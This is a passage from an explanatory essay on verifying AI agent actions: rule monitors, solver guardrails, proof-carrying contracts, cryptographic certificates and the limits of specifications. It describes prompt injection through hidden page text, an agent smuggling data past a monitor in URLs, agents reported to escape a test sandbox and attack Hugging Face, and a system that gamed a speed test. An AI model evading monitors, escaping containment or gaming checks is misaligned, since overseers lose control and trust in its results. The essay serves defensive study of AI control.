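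### Practical costs and remaining risks

Ciliberto and colleagues give no measurements of how well the system works in practice. A safe action may not run because the agent doesn't find a proof within the time limit. Writing the contract and describing the tools also takes work. The researchers hope to reduce this work with standard contracts and reusable modules, such as a payment module that comes with proofs about its ledger.

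They propose measuring whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time, and whether the system completes useful work at a reasonable cost. Any test should report completed tasks as well as violations, since a system that rejected every action would never violate a contract.

If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent reads, including the family's emails, even if every tool call has a valid proof. The parties have to decide whether to accept this privacy risk or run the model somewhere more private.

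A contract can also harm people who never signed it. For example, two companies could use one to enforce a price-fixing agreement. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts might need outside approval before an Airlock will run them.

### Rules, solvers and cryptographic certificates

Many permission systems don't ask the agent for a proof. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes a monitor that applies fixed rules to each action and the actions before it. The paper's example is an agent that tests a client's websites for security flaws. The agent may make at most 10,000 requests, can only contact addresses under example.com, and can only use two kinds of request that fetch information. It may send its findings only to the operator's dashboard.

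When a page redirects the agent to example-corp.com, the monitor blocks the request because that address is outside the permitted range. It also blocks the agent if hidden text on a page prompts it to send the findings to a stranger's site. Lean has checked the core proof that every sequence of actions the monitor allows obeys the rules.

That proof assumes that every action goes through the monitor and that the monitor records it correctly. For encrypted web traffic, the monitor must inspect each request before encryption to identify its type. The guarantee doesn't cover the contents of permitted messages, so an agent could hide its findings in the web address of an allowed request, where an attacker who had taken over the client's site could read them.

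*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. The agent submits each action in a fixed format, and trusted software translates it into a formula. Z3 then checks whether the formula contradicts the current state or the safety rules. If an agent with a daily limit of 500 transfers 300 and then tries to transfer 250, the total of 550 would exceed the limit, so the system blocks the second transfer.

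In small tests with five models, this system was right every time. A language model acting as judge was right between 43% and 100% of the time. Rules that checked each transfer separately were right only 50% of the time with four of the models. But a simple rule with a running total would also have caught the split transfers, so the result is only weak evidence for the benefit of a solver. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, not counting the agent's time to propose an action.

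The solver approves an action if at least one outcome satisfies the rules. This check is enough in Wu and colleagues' model, where every action has exactly one outcome. But suppose a transfer of 490 carries an unknown fee of up to 20, and the formula leaves the fee open. The solver would approve the transfer because a fee of 5 would keep the total within the limit of 500, even though a fee of 20 would exceed it. The Airlock would reject the transfer because the agent would have to prove that every possible fee was acceptable.

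A company may want to show that an action follows its rules without revealing the data behind it. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes translating each rule into arithmetic, where zero means true and any positive number means false. Suppose an agent may pay exactly 40 euros, to either customer 3 or customer 7. If a is the amount and c is the customer's number, the rule becomes

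(a − 40)^2 + (c − 3)^2 × (c − 7)^2 = 0.

A payment rule can be written as an expression that equals zero only when the payment is allowed. The squared difference between two numbers is zero only when they are equal. Adding these squares works as "and", because the sum is zero only if every part is zero. Multiplying them works as "or", because the product is zero if any part is zero. For example, a rule that allows only payments of 40 euros to customer 3 or customer 7 becomes (amount − 40)² + (customer − 3)² × (customer − 7)². Paying 40 euros to customer 7 gives 0 + 16 × 0 = 0, which passes. Paying the same amount to customer 5 gives 0 + 4 × 4 = 16, which fails.

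The agent then attaches a short cryptographic proof that it has data for which the expression is zero. The receiver can check the proof without repeating the computation and, in some versions, without seeing the private data. With those versions, a company could show that a payment is within its budget without revealing the budget. Like Freivalds' check, this check has a small chance of error, and it also depends on the security of the cryptography. Gabbay lists measuring the resources needed to produce these proofs as future work.

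The table compares the four approaches. All of them also depend on a good specification.

| Approach | Who does the work for each action | What it can express | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (David and colleagues) | The monitor | Permitted targets and actions, budgets, declared recipients | That the monitor sees and records every action correctly |
| Solver (Wu and colleagues) | The solver | Constraints that the solver can settle | The solver, the translation into formulas and the record of the current state |
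| Contract with proofs (Ciliberto and colleagues) | The agent finds a proof and the Airlock checks it | Any precise condition on the recorded state | The proof checker, the Airlock, the tool descriptions and the agent's isolation |
| Cryptographic certificate (Gabbay) | The agent or a helper produces a proof and the receiver checks it | Conditions that translate into arithmetic, including on private data | The translation, the cryptography and its settings |

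In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) measured how much an incomplete specification can matter, using a system that checked conditions on an agent's file operations in Lean before they ran. The system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the test inserted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and blocked no legitimate deletions or similar operations.

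Koomullil had set a target of 95% before the test. The system missed the other unsafe actions because they satisfied every condition it had. Its log showed which conditions were missing, so developers could add them to block those attacks in future. But in real use, the agent may already have deleted the files by the time the log reveals a gap.

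## What the cases share and where checking stops being cheap

A wrong guess about a branch delays a processor by a few nanoseconds, but an agent can delete somebody's files if the conditions its actions must satisfy are incomplete. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Guess | Check | Fallback | Freedom left to the guesser | What a bad guess can still cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | The next few tokens | The large model's probabilities | The large model's own token | None, apart from near-ties | Time |
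| Learned index | A record's position | A search of the sorted keys | A search of the whole table | None | Time and memory |
| Branch prediction | The direction of a branch | The computed condition | Running the other path | None | Time, and secrets left in the cache |
| Agent running ahead | The next action or result | The main model's real choice | The main model's own call | None over committed actions | Time, fees and leaked queries |
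| Proof search | A proof | The kernel | None | Any valid proof | Computation, or a false theorem if the kernel has a bug |
| Program with a safety proof | The proof | A proof checker | Refusing to run the program | Anything the safety policy allows | A useful program doesn't run |
| Program accepted on tests | A program | A limited set of inputs | A person fixes it | Its behaviour on all other inputs | Wrong results in use |
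| Learned controller | A command | Whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe | A verified controller | Any command that passes | Slow travel and unnecessary stops |
| Agent under a contract | An action and a proof | The kernel | The control routine | Any action the clauses allow | An unfinished task or a badly spent budget |

In speculative decoding, learned indexes, branch prediction and agents that run ahead, the system already has a slower way to get the result and can check the guess against it. In the other cases, people have to write down in advance what counts as acceptable, and many different answers may qualify. Checking then takes human time as well as computer time.

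### One example or every case

A single example is enough to establish some claims. One proof shows that a theorem is provable, and one input that makes a program fail shows that the program is unsafe. Kang and Kim contrast these claims, which logicians call Σ₁, with claims that no example exists, which logicians call Π₁. "This program never fails" is a Π₁ claim. It covers every input and runs of any length, so no list of passed tests can establish it, and it needs a proof.

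Guessing and checking therefore helps an attacker more directly than a defender. An attacker needs only one input that works and can confirm it by running it, while a defender needs to know that no such input exists, which a failed search can't show. Kang and Kim give the example of an isolated test environment that had been tested but never proved secure. OpenAI's agents broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In mathematics, a failed search wastes only computation, because nobody treats it as evidence that a theorem has no proof.

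The limit that Kang and Kim proved for proof search also applies to testing. A better guesser finds failures sooner, but it doesn't change which questions the loop can settle. Suppose a testing tool tries a fixed number of inputs on each program, calls the program safe if none of them causes a failure, and is wrong about only a thousand programs. With a list of those exceptions added, the tool would correctly sort every possible program into safe and unsafe, which no tool can do.

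No tool can do that, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can predict what every program will eventually do. The same argument rules out any other finite number of exceptions, so the tool must be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs, however it chooses its inputs. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle somebody could check every state of one, but even 300 bits have about 2 × 10^90 possible states.

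People can still prove that a particular program is safe. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out a failure. Suppose a program has a counter that starts at 0. Each step adds 6 or subtracts 4, and the program crashes if the counter ever equals 15. A million runs without a crash wouldn't prove that the next run is safe. The proof uses the invariant that the counter is even. It starts even and each step keeps it even, so it can never equal 15.

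Finding an invariant again means finding a single example, so an untrusted model can propose one and a kernel can check the proof. The search can fail, because some safe programs have no safety proof in a given theory. Once found, an invariant can also reduce a claim about a whole journey to a quick check at each step. In the braking example, the invariant is that the car has enough room to stop, and the decision module approves only commands that keep this true.

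### Where risk remains after a proof

Kang and Kim identify four places where a system with a valid-looking safety proof can still go wrong:

- **The checker** may accept an invalid proof, as Lean's kernel did in 2026.
- **The theory**, meaning the axioms and rules behind the proof, may contradict itself and so prove false statements.
- **The definitions** may not capture what people mean by "safe". The main theorem about xv6, for example, doesn't say that private data stays private.
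- **The match between model and deployed system** may be poor. The delivery robot, for example, stayed within its limit in every simulation but not on the real track.

The theory is probably the smallest worry. If it proved an unsafe program safe, somebody could run the program on the input that makes it fail and turn that run into a proof that the program is unsafe. The theory would then contradict itself, so a consistent theory can't prove an unsafe program safe. Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, but mathematicians have studied the question for a century, and every proof in the theory relies on the same assumption of consistency. The match with the deployed system needs checking for each new system.

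The definitions and the model can fail at the same time. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that had to make a simple database faster. The test used predictable values, so the system stored only a starting number from which it could regenerate them, and reported about six times the speed. The specification didn't require the database to keep whatever its users put in, and the test data were more regular than real data. A proof that the program met this specification on this data would have been valid.

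Extra automated reviewers don't solve the problem if they all rely on the same incomplete specification. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can prove that a specification captures everything people want or that a model, however detailed, includes everything relevant.

When a system has few possible inputs, people can sometimes specify the correct output for every input and check them all. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and for each pair x and y it must return (x + y) mod 256. A checker can test every pair, but it would still miss problems with speed or power consumption unless somebody specified requirements for those too.

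### Moving a payroll system

Suppose an employer with 10,000 staff asks an agent to move its payroll to a new system. The agent works in a private copy, which people can delete and rebuild as often as they like, and a trusted program compares the copy with the old records.

The number of rows changes if the agent loses a record, but not if it drops one employee and enters another twice. The total payroll stays the same if Anna gets 100 euros too much and Ben 100 euros too little, so the program also has to compare totals for each employee. By comparing every field, it can also catch two swapped bank accounts. These checks are exact and take little time or compute to repeat.

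However, they show only that the new records match the old ones, which may be wrong. Canada's federal government is replacing its Phoenix pay system. The Government of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* reports that more than 233,000 pay transactions were outstanding in September 2025, affecting over 133,000 employees. The audit warned that existing errors could move to the new system. An exact copy would preserve them, just as lossless decoding preserves the large model's mistakes.

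The program needs a precise statement of the pay and tax rules to check whether the new system calculates pay correctly. Suppose tax is 20% on the first 4,000 euros a month and 40% on the rest, and an employee who joins halfway through the month earns 3,000 euros. The tax is 600 euros if the 4,000-euro threshold applies in full, but 800 euros (20% of 2,000 plus 40% of 1,000) if the threshold is halved for half a month. An expert has to find out which is right, and there may be hundreds of such cases.

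Employers can also run both systems side by side and compare the results. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) lists data migration and parallel testing among its key projects. But a parallel run covers only situations that arise during the test, and a rule for parental leave may not come up in a given month.

Even a precise specification can be too weak. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

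Some of these faults are easy to expose by altering a correct answer. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. The specification also accepts [2], so it must be missing something. But only the user can say what the program was supposed to do.

Software can at least ask the user better questions. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. A payroll agent could similarly show an expert the half-month case and ask whether the tax should be 600 or 800 euros.

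Some payroll questions have no answer to look up. If an employee says a manager promised a bonus and the manager denies it, somebody has to hear both sides and decide. The rules may also be in dispute. Canadian HR Reporter's *From Phoenix to Dayforce* reports that the Canadian government hadn't agreed on simpler pay rules with the unions, so it is building additions to the new system to handle the existing rules, at an estimated cost of at least $4 million a year.

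Once the bank has sent the salaries, deleting the private copy no longer helps. The employer can ask for an overpayment back, but an underpaid employee may already have missed a rent payment. Krentsel and colleagues recommend starting with a small group. If an error affects 200 of 10,000 staff, a random group of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. About two people then get the wrong pay instead of 200. An error that affects one employee in 10,000 has a 1% chance of appearing in the group. A trusted program should choose the group, since the agent could pick easy cases.

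### How review time limits the gain

The table shows estimates of the staff time for this migration, based on assumed figures. With exact checks, staff spend 100 hours on mismatches in the records. Without exact checks, staff spend 12 minutes reviewing each employee's record, which takes 2,000 hours in total. In both cases, the agent halves the time experts spend on the rules but can't decide the 600 disputes, which take an hour each.

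| Work | No agent (hours) | Agent with exact checks (hours) | Agent without exact checks (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and comparing records | 2,400 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Pay and tax rules | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Disputes | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 4,000 | 1,200 | 3,100 |

The agent reduces staff time by a factor of 3.3 with exact checks but only 1.3 without them, although it does the same work in both cases. Even an infinitely fast agent that never made a mistake in the records would leave 1,100 hours of staff time, a reduction by a factor of 3.6. A tenfold reduction would require the whole job to take 400 hours, and the disputes alone take longer than that.

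*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) describes this limit with a simple model. If a share s of the work needs people, the gain can't exceed 1/s. Here people have to do 1,100 of the 4,000 hours, or 27.5%, so the gain can't exceed 1/0.275, or about 3.6. Better checks reduce the time people spend reviewing answers, but people still have to decide what the right answer should be.

Liang also concludes that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. This assumes that each decision is separate, which is only partly true of payroll. A decision about the half-month case covers everyone who starts halfway through a month, so an employer with 100,000 staff wouldn't need ten times as many rules, though it would probably have about ten times as many disputes. Some delays don't depend on effort, such as the two months needed for two monthly parallel runs, however fast the agent works.

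Two other 2026 papers predict that human checking will limit what AI can deliver. *Beyond Code Generation* warns that companies pay for AI tools before they plan who will check the results, so the backlog moves from writing to checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats people's capacity to check results as the scarce resource once the work is cheap.

One way to save that capacity is to check a tool once and use it many times. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) compares such a tool to a laboratory instrument, which staff test against known samples and then trust for later measurements. The program that compares payroll records could be tested and trusted in the same way. But an agent that answers research questions gets a different task each time, and often no test can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

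*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes that people stop reading verified code and review only its specifications and some automatic measurements. It estimates that this would cut the attention needed for review by more than 90%, but that figure is a goal, not a measurement. The reduction would be much smaller for a system like xv6, whose definitions are long compared with its code.

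### Can more of the work become checkable?

A more ambitious answer is to make it possible to check much more of the world exactly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, which describes mathematically what an AI system's actions would do, with a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does. The paper argues that tests alone can't give enough confidence in powerful systems, because testers may miss a failure that an attacker or an unfamiliar situation later exposes.

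Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, none at all, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every situation. They place hand-written rules for a few limited properties at level 3, and acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as a system's work becomes more general. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, for example, would require defining harm and modeling what might happen to each person who follows the advice.

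The best-known objection is that this only moves the problem. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a speaker who maintained a popular software-testing library points out that somebody still has to show the world model matches the world. The speaker's example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans, which would take far more biology than anyone knows. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough.

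Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps holds in the real world with probability at least 0.999^1000, or about 37%. This guarantee is valid but weak, so a long task needs an extremely accurate model.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need a good understanding of the world, so good enough models of it must be possible. But a safety proof may need a much more complete model than the AI does, because the proof has to rule out every dangerous plan, while the AI needs only one that works.

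Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024. The programme was originally meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme is now meant to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in 2027.

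ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools because general models had improved faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple suggests a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, which would protect internet connections between facilities such as power stations. An American military programme provides a good precedent, since its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

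This progress favours the narrower version of the proposal. AI has made proofs much easier to find, and they suit software because people can describe it precisely. AI hasn't solved the problem of describing everything else that precisely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety in its research agenda but says world models based soundly on physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

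Writing specifications is getting faster where the subject is already precise. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that AI agents and people formalised about 1,000 entries from a reference work on mathematical functions in two person-months, or roughly 20 minutes of human time per entry. People still had to choose between definitions and add conditions the reference work left unstated.

The results for agents are worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a benchmark on which language models translated instructions into a formal planning language. Only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. In another study covered by the review, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Blocking single actions wasn't enough, as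 with a learned controller that can keep trying. Dantas and colleagues rate most of the evidence as very uncertain, since it comes from one or two studies per claim, so these percentages may change a lot.

Most valuable work has no usable specification for the whole task, but a safety rule only has to cover part of it. Nobody can write down everything an employer wants from a payroll system, let alone from a research programme or a business strategy. The employer could still hold any payment that differs from the previous month's by more than 10% until a person approves it. This rule takes a few lines of code, doesn't need to encode any tax law, and would stop the worst errors before any money moved. It wouldn't catch a misread tax rule that deducts 5% too much from everyone's pay.
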